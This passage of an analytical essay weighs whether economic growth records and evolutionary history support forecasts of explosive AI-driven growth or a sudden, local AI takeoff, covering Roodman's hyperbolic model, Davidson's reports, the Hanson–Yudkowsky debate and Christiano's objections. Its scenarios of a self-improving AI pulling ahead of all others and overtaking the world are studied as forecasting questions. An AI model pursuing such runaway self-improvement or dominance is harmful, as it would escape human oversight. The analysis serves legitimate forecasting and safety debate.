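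### Growth that rises with size

Roodman did his work for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know what the shape of past growth implied about the future. Informally, his model is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B* + δ + a random shock

Here *Y* is world output, *s* sets the strength of the feedback from output to growth, and δ is a constant, usually a small rate of loss. The exponent *B* matters most because growth is exponential if *B* is 0 and hyperbolic if it is above 0. Without shocks, hyperbolic growth has a singularity date. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half.

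Earlier curves described history as a smooth line with errors scattered around it. In Roodman's model, the shocks carry forward, so a plague or an early invention affects everything that comes later. He simulated many alternative histories, all starting in 10,000 BC with output of $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars). The median date at which output explodes is 1527, but in one history it explodes before 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000.

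Starting instead from actual 2019 output of $73.6 trillion moves the median to 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is then about 1 in 10^69. That number only describes certainty within the model, and Roodman rightly doesn't treat it as a probability about the world. He had hoped that adding randomness would let the model avoid infinite output. When it didn't, he took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse. In a related simulation, he let growth use up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a crash.

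### Testing the model against later growth

Unlike a milestone list, this model can be fitted to part of the record and checked against the rest. Roodman fitted it to the figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated the test for later dates, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, a series of 14 such tests would contain three results in a row above the 90th percentile only about 1% of the time. Growth in the nineteenth century therefore looks like a break with earlier history.

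Since 1990, the model's predictions have been too high rather than too low. Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions. None of these misses is large, but four in a row suggest that something has changed.

Roodman reposted the paper in May 2026 with data that still end in 2019, and the gap has widened since 2019. On a smooth curve with his values for *B* and the explosion date, output would have grown by about 70% between 2019 and 2026 and would now be growing by nearly 9% a year. It has actually grown by about 3% a year, or less than 25% in total.

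Both failures are hard to see on Roodman's chart, where output follows a straight line and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples. The chart has the same kind of time axis as Kurzweil's, counted back from 2047, so the 119 years from 1900 to 2019 take up almost as much width as the ten thousand years before AD 1. Roodman's statistical tests found a break that is not visible on the chart.

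### Why the record should leave out biology

Roodman also assembled figures going back to a million years BC, but he prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because the earlier numbers are largely conjecture. His example is Kenneth Weiss's 1984 estimate of half a million people for the period between 500,000 and a million years BC. Weiss multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which actually gives nearly ten million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. Hanson had used the half-million figure as one of the two early populations behind his doubling time for hunters.

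His other reason is language. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry counts seven major transitions in the history of life. The last is natural language, which Roodman dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Roodman suggests that before then, a better handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. With language, people could pass an idea on to strangers, who could improve it. Davidson adds that people couldn't accumulate much capital until they settled in one place.

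Both of Roodman's reasons apply even more strongly to the biological part of a milestone list. No estimate of economic output exists for the Cambrian, and a useful mutation in an early mammal spread mainly through its offspring. A forecaster who accepts these reasons can't use the gaps between the first mammals, primates and apes as further support for Roodman's curve.

His model also performs badly when he extends it to the whole million years. The fitted value of *B* is almost the same, 0.52, but running this version forward from the beginning gives a 98% chance that the human economy eventually collapses, probably within the first few hundred thousand years. Since the model can't account for early humans, it is poor support for a single law running from the first cells to AI.

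### The feedback between people and ideas

The economic record has a better candidate for a mechanism than the milestone lists do. A simple example by Roodman, published by Open Philanthropy, starts with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, the economy doubles all four. Twice as many equally skilled workers with twice as many machines would produce twice as much, just as two copies of the original economy would. Technology that is twice as good doubles output again, to four units a year.

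The economy now has four times as much to invest. If the first generation added one unit to each input, the second adds four, taking each from 2 to 6. Because the inputs triple, output grows ninefold, to 36, whereas it only quadrupled in the previous generation.

Technology causes the acceleration because people can share an idea without using it up. Two factories can use the same design at once, even though each needs its own machines. For most of history, new ideas raised output, which fed more people, who then had more ideas. Economists such as Michael Kremer have used this feedback to explain why growth sped up.

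According to Davidson, the feedback stopped around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. More output then made people richer instead of increasing the population. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

If the feedback drove the acceleration, growth in the richest countries should have stopped speeding up soon after the feedback broke. That is roughly what happened, since output per person in those countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no upward trend. World growth kept rising until about 1960, mainly because poorer countries were catching up. This supports the theory, but less strongly than if economists had predicted the slowdown, because they had already seen it when they worked out the explanation.

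Kremer found a more independent test. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with the largest populations should have ended up with the best technology. In 1500, the five regions ranked in exactly that order, which would happen by chance only one time in 120. But Eurasia also had more domesticable plants and animals than Australia did, and that alone might have put it ahead. With only five cases, it's hard to separate the two explanations.

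Growth may also have stopped accelerating because good ideas became harder to find. Davidson takes this explanation seriously because research in the United States has needed ever more effort to produce the same percentage improvement. But in several growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating despite this difficulty if population had continued to rise with output. He concludes that the fall in birth rates was probably decisive, though he accepts that the models could be wrong.

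Economists also struggle to explain why growth has been so steady since then. Roodman shows that if output feeds back into every input, including technology, growth almost never settles at a constant rate. He simulated two economies whose initial stocks of capital, skills and technology differed by only about a third of one per cent. The one that started poorer stagnated, while the other exploded in about 1800. So even someone who knew the right mechanism might be unable to predict when growth would explode.

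### How AI could restore the feedback

If AI systems could do people's work, more output could again produce more workers. An economy could invest in computers, run more AI systems on them, and use the ideas those systems produced to build better computers and software. Davidson argues that this would restore the link between output and workers that broke in 1880, with extra output leading to more AI systems rather than more children.

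His shorter account, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), gives explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10%. He multiplies a more than 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes growth of 30% a year. An appendix outline in the longer report puts the probability of explosive growth at about 30%. Davidson also sees at least a 25% chance of a slowdown that would leave the world economy doubling only about every 50 years by 2100.

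The first of his two estimates now looks too low, because AI has advanced far since 2021. Raising it to 80% and leaving the second at one in three would give a product of about 27%. Almost nothing in that revision depends on ancient history. The long record is mainly relevant to the second estimate, because it suggests that the feedback can accelerate growth once it operates.

Davidson relies on economic models as well as history. In standard models built to explain growth since 1900, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there aren't enough workers to use them all. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears and many of the same models predict explosive growth.

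The main difficulty is that AI might automate most jobs without automating all the essential ones. In Davidson's example, machines make bread and cheese almost instantly, but a person still has to assemble the sandwiches, so that person sets the pace. Similarly, farming became so productive that it is now a small part of rich economies, and further gains hardly affect total growth. Davidson replies that growth could still rise sharply for a while before the remaining tasks held it back. He puts the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at under one half, but says he spent very little time on the question.

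The economists in a survey he cites were much less open to the possibility. Each gave at least a 90% chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and didn't mention AI or the longer acceleration. Their answers reflect how steady the recent record looks, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if AI could replace workers.

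### Did growth accelerate before the industrial revolution?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel disputes the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this acceleration continued an older trend, and thinks a single transition fits the data at least as well.

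His main complaint is that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Roodman's early population figures come from the same source Kremer relied on, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally made up numbers.

The economic record may also be circular, because McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. An economist who uses those estimates to measure the economy may only recover their opinion. Other population series don't help much because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures.

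Early output figures are weaker still. Estimates of income per person exist for only a few dates, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. In his series, world income per person therefore drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. Roodman gave ancient figures less weight, and when he moved them to the edges of their plausible ranges, the predicted date of explosive growth shifted by less than five years. This shows only that recent figures largely determine the date, and doesn't make the ancient part of the curve more trustworthy.

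In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano agreed that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration. He still thought continuous acceleration was the better guess, because a model with three separate eras needs more adjustable parameters and fits the period after 1500 badly.

He also argued that population growth could hardly have been constant from 10,000 BC to 1700. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, far more than anyone believes. But this argument depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is much more plausible.

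Garfinkel reported a regression on population up to 1700 in which the exponent corresponding to *B* could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data couldn't rule out constant exponential growth, but it also includes moderate acceleration. Garfinkel put little trust in the data.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested too strong a claim, that the growth rate rises in direct proportion to size (a *B* of 1). Any value above 0 leads to a singularity if the trend continues, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. He is right about the mathematics, but the early data can't establish that *B* was above 0 either.

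The data are much better for the period after 1500, but they don't settle whether growth accelerates continuously or in jumps. Garfinkel notes that potatoes and maize from the Americas caused much of the Old World's population growth then, and this exchange of crops could happen only once. He also describes the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation of the industrial revolution, in which trade had made English wages unusually high, while coal was unusually cheap. Machines that saved labour by burning coal were therefore worth developing in England but not elsewhere. If accounts like these are right, growth sped up because of particular circumstances, and a larger economy doesn't guarantee that similar circumstances will recur.

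Roodman accepts that growth may come in episodes and puts significant weight on the possibility that those episodes are all over. But he points out that Hanson's growth modes are episodes too, and they lead to forecasts at least as dramatic as his own. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, argues that distinct modes would weaken the case for explosive growth but not destroy it. The economic models in which AI causes an explosion would still stand, and past jumps would still show that growth rates can change. This is a reasonable defence of the broad conclusion, but it gives up the smooth curve, and without the curve there is no reason to pick 2047.

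### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Economists might be able to detect AI-driven explosive growth before it happens. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) examines what signs to look for. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes a typical simulation. The number of workers stays the same, while better technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. Firms can substitute computers for workers fairly easily (the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, and any value above 1 means enough capital could replace any worker). Capital's share of income slowly rises, and economic growth speeds up even though innovation doesn't.

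Nordhaus then checked American data for such signs, including trends in wages, productivity, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. As Davidson reports, five of seven tests showed no movement towards a singularity. The other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive only in about 2100. (The blog post gives a slightly different tally, with four of six predictions failing.)

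These tests are more relevant to AI than either historical record because they check whether the mechanism is operating now. But the data end in 2014. Davidson thinks the tests are evidence against explosive growth before 2040 and only weak evidence about later decades. Broad statistics may also miss a small sector that is growing very fast, and machine learning was a tiny part of the economy in 2014. We would learn more by repeating the tests with data from the 2020s than by making new estimates of the Bronze Age population.

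### The two records compared

| Criterion | Milestone lists | World output since 10,000 BC |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity throughout? | No | Yes, although early output is mostly population |
| Chosen before anyone saw the pattern? | No | No |
| Quality of early data | Many dates are sound, but the choice of events is subjective | Very poor |
| Tested mechanism? | No | Partly |
| Independent transitions | Unclear, because compilers decide what counts | Two at most |
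| Can it show a slowdown? | Hardly | Yes |

The economic record's clearest advantages are in the first and last rows. In Davidson's account of Roodman's series, the world economy grew by a factor of only 1.7 between 200 BC and AD 1000, more slowly than in the previous thousand years, and didn't grow at all between 1200 and 1400. A milestone list would almost certainly hide such periods, because a compiler can always find something important to put in them. The economic record can also provide evidence against the claims its users make, as it has since 1990.

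Davidson sees the end of those earlier slowdowns as only weak evidence that the current one will end too. World output has grown more than fivefold since 1970 without further acceleration, a far larger increase than during either of those slowdowns. In the richest countries, growth has been steady for about 120 years. He takes this as a sign of a systematic cause, which fits the explanation based on birth rates.

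Both records have the fault in the second row. When researchers began to study output, they already knew that population had accelerated, and Roodman chose output over population knowing that population growth had slowed. He had a good reason, because output seems a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. But output is also the series that fits best. When Roodman applied the model to French output per person, every figure after 1870 fell below the median prediction. Using output per person, for the world or for the leading economies, delays the predicted explosion by a few decades, but still puts it before 2100.

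Forecast dates are fragile in both records. When Davidson modified Roodman's model to account for the economy's current growth rate, the median year for the start of explosive growth moved from 2043 to 2082, and the 80% range widened from 2034–2065 to 2035–2870. He also tested the effect of leaving out older data. The probability of explosive growth by 2100 is above one half in Roodman's model if the data begin in 1300 or earlier, but not if they begin in 1600. Forecasters who give more weight to recent data can therefore get a very different answer from the same series.

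A better dataset also can't fix the problem of having only one history. The 36 observations of world output aren't independent cases, and neither are the 28 milestones. The output data contain at most two large transitions, to farming and to industry. The economic record is good evidence that growth can speed up enormously, and some evidence that a feedback between ideas and workers can cause it. Whether AI will restore that feedback depends on what AI can do, and neither record contains information about that.

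## Does evolution show how an AI takeoff would work?

The history of life can also be evidence about causes. If we know why change sped up in the past, we can ask whether the same causes would operate in AI. The exact dates hardly matter for this purpose. Yudkowsky used history this way in late 2008, when he and Hanson argued on a blog for several weeks about how suddenly AI would take off. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would go without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

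### Life as a series of searches

Yudkowsky describes the past as a search for designs that work. For about nine billion years after the Big Bang, nothing in the universe built on earlier success. A star that burned longer or brighter didn't pass those traits on to new stars, so each star was in effect a fresh random draw.

The first replicator changed that, because it made copies of itself, some with errors. A few errors produced better replicators, which spread and varied in turn. Yudkowsky thinks the search mattered far more than the amount of material. He imagines replacing several tons of the earliest replicators with a few dozen modern cells. A growth curve for the total mass of life would show a setback, even though evolution had jumped ahead by billions of years. The mass would recover within a few doublings.

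Most later innovations were new products of evolution, such as cats or butterflies, but a few changed the process of evolution itself. Cells kept cooperating molecules together, so they survived or perished as a group. DNA stored information more accurately than earlier molecules, and sex let useful mutations from different ancestors come together in one descendant. Such changes were rare because a mutation that will speed up evolution a thousand generations from now can spread through natural selection only if it also helps its carriers today.

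Human brains can search for new designs much faster than evolution can. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Other animals learn too, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. People pass on their knowledge through language and writing, so scientists can build on earlier science. But the human brain has hardly changed since the invention of farming, and scientists have not yet redesigned it.

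### Why he expects a sudden takeoff in one place

An AI that could rewrite its own design would remove this last fixed part. Yudkowsky argues that progress has accelerated so far even though what produces it has stayed nearly constant, so it should accelerate much more once each improvement also makes the AI better at improving itself.

He illustrates how abrupt this could be with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. It died away when *k* was below 1, but doubled every two minutes when *k* was 1.0006. A reactor at 0.9994 would have been physically almost identical to one at 1.0006. Similarly, an AI whose improvements each led to slightly less than one further improvement would stall, while a slightly better one would take off.

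More hardware alone might push an AI over this threshold. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, and Yudkowsky imagines an AI expanding onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

Yudkowsky doesn't turn any of this into a growth rate. He objects to Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of about a month because the forecast is the same whatever causes the next speed-up. If the cause were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years. For an AI that redesigned itself, he thinks a month could be far too slow.

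He argues from two precedents that one AI could get far ahead of the rest. All known life descends from one early lineage, and humans far surpassed chimpanzees within a few million years of separating from them. He expects something similar with AI because an improvement written for one system would be hard to transfer to another with a different design. In 2008, researchers shared data and a few general algorithms, but hardly anyone could buy learned knowledge and use it in a new program.

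Hanson instead explains the same precedents by how easily others could copy each innovation. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees couldn't copy what made humans successful. People could copy farming and industry, and the pioneers of both had much smaller leads. The history therefore supports a local takeoff only if AI innovations are about as hard to copy as genes.

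So far, AI advances have been much easier to copy than biological ones. Most leading AI developers now use variants of the same design, the transformer. Some publish trained models that anyone can download, and others train their models on a competitor's output. A company might still gain a large lead by keeping its best system secret, but ordinary business secrecy doesn't resemble the barrier between species.

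Yudkowsky also said in advance what would count against his view. If programmers, rather than the AI itself, pushed a system smoothly up to average human ability, that would weaken his view somewhat. If they kept pushing it past very clever people to mildly superhuman ability and there was still no intelligence explosion, his analysis would be wrong. Progress up to 2026 looks a good deal like the first outcome, since people have driven most of it with ever larger amounts of computing power. The second is still undecided, because AI now does a growing share of AI research and its abilities are uneven enough for people to disagree about when it has passed the human level.

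### Hanson's demand for tested categories

More generally, Hanson objects that new theories are too easy to invent. He argues that a forecaster should use concepts that have already worked on familiar cases, just as someone who explains the empty regions of the distant universe with a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. Economists have spent decades testing their ideas about innovation and growth, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his account of search on his own.

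Hanson tried to use history to test the idea that changes to the search process matter most. If it is right, the biggest increases in growth should have followed the start of natural selection and of human culture, with smaller ones after cells, sex, writing and science. One standard list of dramatic events in the fossil record consists of the first cells, filament-shaped bacteria, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and animals. At most two of these five, cells and sex, changed how evolution searched. Recent history doesn't fit the idea well either, because writing was too rare to have caused farming, and scientific thinking appeared in many places before the industrial revolution without having much effect.

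Yudkowsky replied in the debate that he had never claimed such a ranking. An innovation can be enormous because it opens up new possibilities, as the specialised cells of animals did, without changing the search process at all. He also rejected population growth as a measure of evolutionary progress. A new kind of wolf that needs 10% more food and hunts 20% better will replace the older kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, there will be fewer wolves.

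The wolf example is sound biology, but it makes Yudkowsky's theory harder to test. Hanson said that if the theory couldn't be connected to the historical record, he hoped there was other data behind it. Yudkowsky answered that a rough prediction needs less support than a precise one. Biologists can say confidently that nobody will find a fossil rabbit from before the Cambrian, even if they can't predict how fast a species will change. Yudkowsky's argument is fair as long as the prediction stays rough. The claim that self-improving AI will speed up progress may be rough enough, but the claim that one AI could overtake the world in days needs much more support.

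### Can four past cases form a reference class?

Yudkowsky's main defence is that a self-improving AI would be too different from earlier transitions for anyone to forecast from them. He distinguishes three kinds of problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket because they understand its parts precisely. People predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping do better to ask when they finished last year than to imagine each trip to the shops. When a problem has new causes, he thinks neither method works, and the best anyone can do is reason about those causes and draw loose conclusions where the arguments strongly favour one side.

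*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that past cases are a poor guide when the new case differs from them more than they differ from one another. One warning sign is that people pick different reference classes. Kurzweil picked the steady improvement of computer chips, Hanson picked his growth modes, and an online commenter picked "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have never come true.

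Computer chips are an example of how extrapolating a trend can go wrong. With human engineers, chip performance had doubled about every 18 months. If the engineers ran on computers, the next doubling would let them think twice as fast, so the following one would take nine months, then four and a half, and performance would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky uses this calculation, which he doesn't believe, to show that the old trend depended on the speed of human thought, so nobody should expect it to continue unchanged once that speed changes.

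The population curve of 1960 supports him here, because forecasters who looked only at the curve couldn't have seen its failure coming.

Hanson replies that no two events are alike in every respect, so a comparison only requires that they share the features relevant to the question. He considers growth economics relevant because an AI takeoff would be, among other things, a sudden speed-up in growth. He told Yudkowsky there was a 25% to 50% chance that his own series wouldn't continue roughly as before.

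Yudkowsky then asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction. This means his rule can fail when something truly new is about to happen.

Yudkowsky's method might still have failed. He admits that if he had watched the first replicator, he might have expected it to stop at the edge of its tidal pool. He also couldn't think of a past case in which reasoning about causes had competed directly with extrapolation across such a change, so his method has no track record either. Both kinds of forecast are best treated as tentative.

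### What our ancestors' brains reveal

Yudkowsky's best attempt to draw evidence from evolution concerns diminishing returns. If they were steep enough, a self-improving AI would soon stop improving. He argues that human ancestry rules out the most severe version of this. Our brains are only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and have much the same overall anatomy, but people have been to the Moon, so that difference in ability didn't require a brain a thousand times larger.

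He also infers that more efficient wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When more efficient wiring evolved, the brain could have shrunk and saved energy without losing any abilities, but it grew instead. Similarly, efficient bulbs can make lighting so cheap that people end up spending more on it.

Genetics gives him another limit on how far returns could have fallen. A mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about

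2 ln(*N*) / *s*

generations to do so. For a population of 100,000, this gives:

| Reproductive advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 768 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | about 7,700 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | about 77,000 |

At 25 years per generation, 77,000 generations is 1.9 million years. If the advantage from each improvement to the brain had fallen a hundredfold, evolution would have made very little further progress in the time available. It did make progress, so the advantage can't have fallen that far.

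But the formula limits the reproductive value of being cleverer, which isn't the same as the gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if people chose the wittiest available partner, a tiny difference in wit could have had a large effect on the number of children. Hanson also objected to the comparison of brain sizes, saying during the 2008 debate that a factor of four was far from enough to show that returns don't diminish.

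### From steady returns to an explosion

Even if Yudkowsky is right that returns stayed roughly constant, it isn't obvious that an explosion follows. A simple model shows why. Let *E* be all the effort that has gone into improving a mind, and let its ability be *A* = *E*^*p*. If *p* is 1, equal amounts of effort bring equal gains, and if *p* is below 1, the gains shrink. Natural selection supplied effort from outside at a more or less steady rate. A self-improving AI supplies its own effort, at a rate that depends on its ability:

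d*E*/d*t* = *A* = *E*^*p*

The table shows how long each doubling of ability takes. One unit of time is how long the AI would need, at its starting speed, to repeat all the effort that went into making it.

| Returns to effort | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (*p* = 0.5) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Constant (*p* = 1) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Increasing (*p* = 2) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

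Constant returns produce ordinary exponential growth, which is the boundary between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down. Yudkowsky reads the fossils as showing a linear or slightly faster rise in ability, which puts *p* close to that boundary. A small error in estimating *p* could therefore change the forecast from speeding up to slowing down, or the reverse. To estimate it accurately, we would need to know how fast each ancestor could have done useful research, which we can't determine from skulls.

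The model also doesn't specify how long a unit of time is. If it is a week, even constant returns would transform the world within months, but if it is a century, increasing returns would barely matter to anyone alive today. Yudkowsky expects it to be short because computers perform sequential steps millions of times faster than neurons. He may well be right, but the evidence comes from computing, not from evolution.

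Another possible explanation for the human lead is that most of it came from crossing a threshold once, when language let knowledge build up over generations. An AI couldn't cross the same threshold again. Yudkowsky answers that we may have only just crossed it. People explain ideas to each other slowly in words, whereas AI systems could copy entire skills and make thousands of duplicates of their best researcher. He finds it hard to believe that such a young species is already 99% of the way past the threshold. His argument makes further gains plausible, but he accepts that we can't tell from growth records alone how large they would be.

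### Evolution wasn't aiming at technology

Paul Christiano raised a more damaging objection in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, arguing that natural selection had never favoured the ability to do science or build complicated machines. Chimpanzees need to find food, win allies and raise their young, and they are fairly good at all of these. They are very bad at technology, largely because their ancestors gained almost nothing from being better at it. Fairly simple changes could therefore have made a vast difference once our ancestors began to benefit from tools and shared knowledge.

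As a rough comparison, suppose a car manufacturer's engineers have spent fifty years on fuel economy and never considered speed. The first car they design for speed may be far faster than anything they have built before. A racing team is much less likely to make such a leap, because it has been making the easy improvements all along.

AI developers are more like the racing team because they want useful systems at every stage. Christiano expects them to build AI that is moderately good at research before AI that is extremely good at it. On this view, the sudden human advantage came from a change in what natural selection favored, and AI development need not involve anything similar.

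This seriously weakens the comparison between humans and chimpanzees as evidence for a sudden takeoff. Suppose a species was 90% likely to pull far ahead if intelligence has a natural threshold, and 60% likely if selection merely changed direction. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should end up only 60% confident in a threshold.

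The objection doesn't show that AI progress will be gradual, because developers could neglect an ability for years and then discover that it is easy to improve. That was more plausible when few of them were trying to automate AI research, which is now an explicit goal of the leading companies.

It also does little to weaken Yudkowsky's claim about diminishing returns. He already accepts that selection for intelligence probably intensified among our ancestors. If so, the rapid gains took more selection than the dates alone suggest, but they still show that no severe obstacle lay between an ape's brain and ours.

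### Does the reuse of old parts predict anything?

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) looks for a mechanism in evolutionary developmental biology. Twentieth-century evolutionary theory concentrated on how genes become more or less common in a population. Evolutionary developmental biology added the study of how embryos build bodies, and found that very different animals reuse many of the same core processes. For example, related genes lay out the body from head to tail in both flies and mice. Evolution can produce a new form by changing when and where an old process operates, which is much easier than inventing a new one.

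Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 about the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It could produce far more kinds of protein than early cells used, which made many later innovations easier.

Erden argues that present AI can't build on itself in this way. A neural network that learns one task and then trains on another tends to lose its skill at the first. It can learn both if it trains on them together, so it has enough capacity for both. Engineers also can't easily extract part of what a network has learned and use it elsewhere. Erden believes that lessons from developmental biology could overcome these limits, and that this would make an AI-driven singularity "a grounded prospect".

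New designs should become easier to find as the stock of working parts grows, but we can't predict how quickly, because nobody knows what share of the combinations work or how long it takes to try one. The recombination model that Bellina and colleagues fitted to the milestone lists has the same limitation. Even the direction is uncertain, because animals have shared many of their core processes for over 500 million years, yet most of the major body plans appeared near the beginning of that period. A shortage of good designs that no animal was already using may have offset the ease of recombination.

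Erden's account of what is missing from AI can be tested more directly. It implies that systems will struggle to make discoveries if they can't add to their knowledge without damaging it. Any major discovery that AI makes without a general solution to this problem therefore counts against the account. If researchers solve the problem and AI progress then speeds up sharply, that would be evidence for the mechanism, but it wouldn't let anyone work out a date in advance.

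### Which arguments need history to have accelerated?

One way to separate these arguments is to imagine that the same events had happened in the same order, but with no overall acceleration.

| Inference | What it relies on | Would it survive without acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| The next transition is due by a certain date | Gaps or growth eras that follow a pattern | No |
| The next growth mode will double the economy in weeks | Several speed-ups of similar size | No |
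| Reusing old parts makes innovation ever faster | A long series of innovations at falling cost | No |
| Returns to better brains didn't collapse | Successive stages in one lineage | Mostly |
| A new kind of search can be far faster than the one that produced it | Human design compared with natural selection | Yes |
| One group can leave all others behind | Humans compared with chimpanzees, plus a barrier to copying | Yes |

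The argument about returns is a partial exception because it compares periods of time. In Yudkowsky's version, one stage of human evolution took 3.2 million years and the next took 1.8 million. He admits that a critic could accuse him of just picking three well-known fossils, a problem the milestone lists share. But he only needs to show that the later stage didn't take vastly longer than the earlier one, so his argument can tolerate large errors in the dates.

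A single comparison avoids most of the problems with lists and curves, because we can see that engineers work faster than natural selection without deciding which 28 events matter. But one case can only show that something is possible, and this case isn't random, because of the observer selection effect that Yudkowsky himself lists among the complications.

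## Can the long view show that a great change in our time is not absurd?

A single precedent is enough to refute the claim that something never happens, though it is weak evidence for a forecast. People often dismiss an AI takeoff with such a claim, saying that the world doesn't change so much so quickly. Some writers on AI use the history of growth only to answer this objection, and expect a takeoff for other reasons.

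The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with growth modes, but adds almost at once that "we do not place much weight on this observation". A few pages later, Bostrom writes that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously doesn't depend on fitting curves or extrapolating past growth. He uses the history only to suggest that our sense of what is preposterous may be no more reliable than that of people in earlier ages. They might have found it preposterous that the economy would double several times within one lifetime, which we consider normal.

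An earlier summary, Salamon and Bostrom's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), separates the two kinds of argument more explicitly. They write that past speed-ups don't show that AI will develop faster than today's technology, only that today's pace is "no guarantee" of a similar pace later. Their positive reasons are the speed of software, the ease of copying and testing it, and the feedback loop that Good described. In a 2012 chapter with nearly the same title, Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser also keep the arguments separate, and they decline to assume that technological trends are exponential or even that AI progress will speed up.

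Both of Bostrom's texts illustrate the speed-up with the time human productive capacity takes to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. This took about a million years in early prehistory and two centuries by 5000 BC, and it takes ninety minutes today. The fall from two centuries to ninety minutes is more than a millionfold, but most of it comes from the economy being larger. If an economy as large as today's grew only at the rate farming societies did, it would still add that much capacity about every three days. The growth rate itself has risen by a factor of 40 or 50.

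Scott Alexander uses the record in a similar way in *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He considers whether an AI could advance technology by a century in one year. One objection is that each level of technology needs years of tinkering by many people before anyone can reach the next. Alexander answers that people discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC, so a speed-up of that size must be possible in theory. The comparison shows that the pace can rise more than a hundredfold, but some of what held people back in 4100 BC, such as small populations and the lack of writing, can't be removed a second time.

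The modest argument therefore matters most to people who start from a very low probability. Someone who gave a takeoff one chance in a million because nothing comparable has ever happened should raise that estimate a great deal, but a person who already gives it one chance in ten has allowed for such changes and has no reason to revise the estimate.

### The odds against living at a turning point

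One can accept that great changes happen and still doubt that one will happen in our time. The essayist Freddie deBoer made this case in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024). Humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and he conservatively allows them another 50,000. Someone who lives for 100 years sees 0.033% of those 300,000 years. (DeBoer wrote 0.33%, which Alexander corrected.) He concludes that we should be extremely sceptical of any claim that we live at an especially important time, and more so because people naturally overrate their own era.

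If the arithmetic is right, a forecaster starts from odds of 1 to 3,000 and needs very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 3,000, just to reach an even chance.

But the calculation concerns the single most important period in history. An AI takeoff would transform the world if it only equalled the industrial revolution, even if something larger happened 10,000 years from now. The chance of a change that size depends on how often such changes happen, not on how many years humanity has left.

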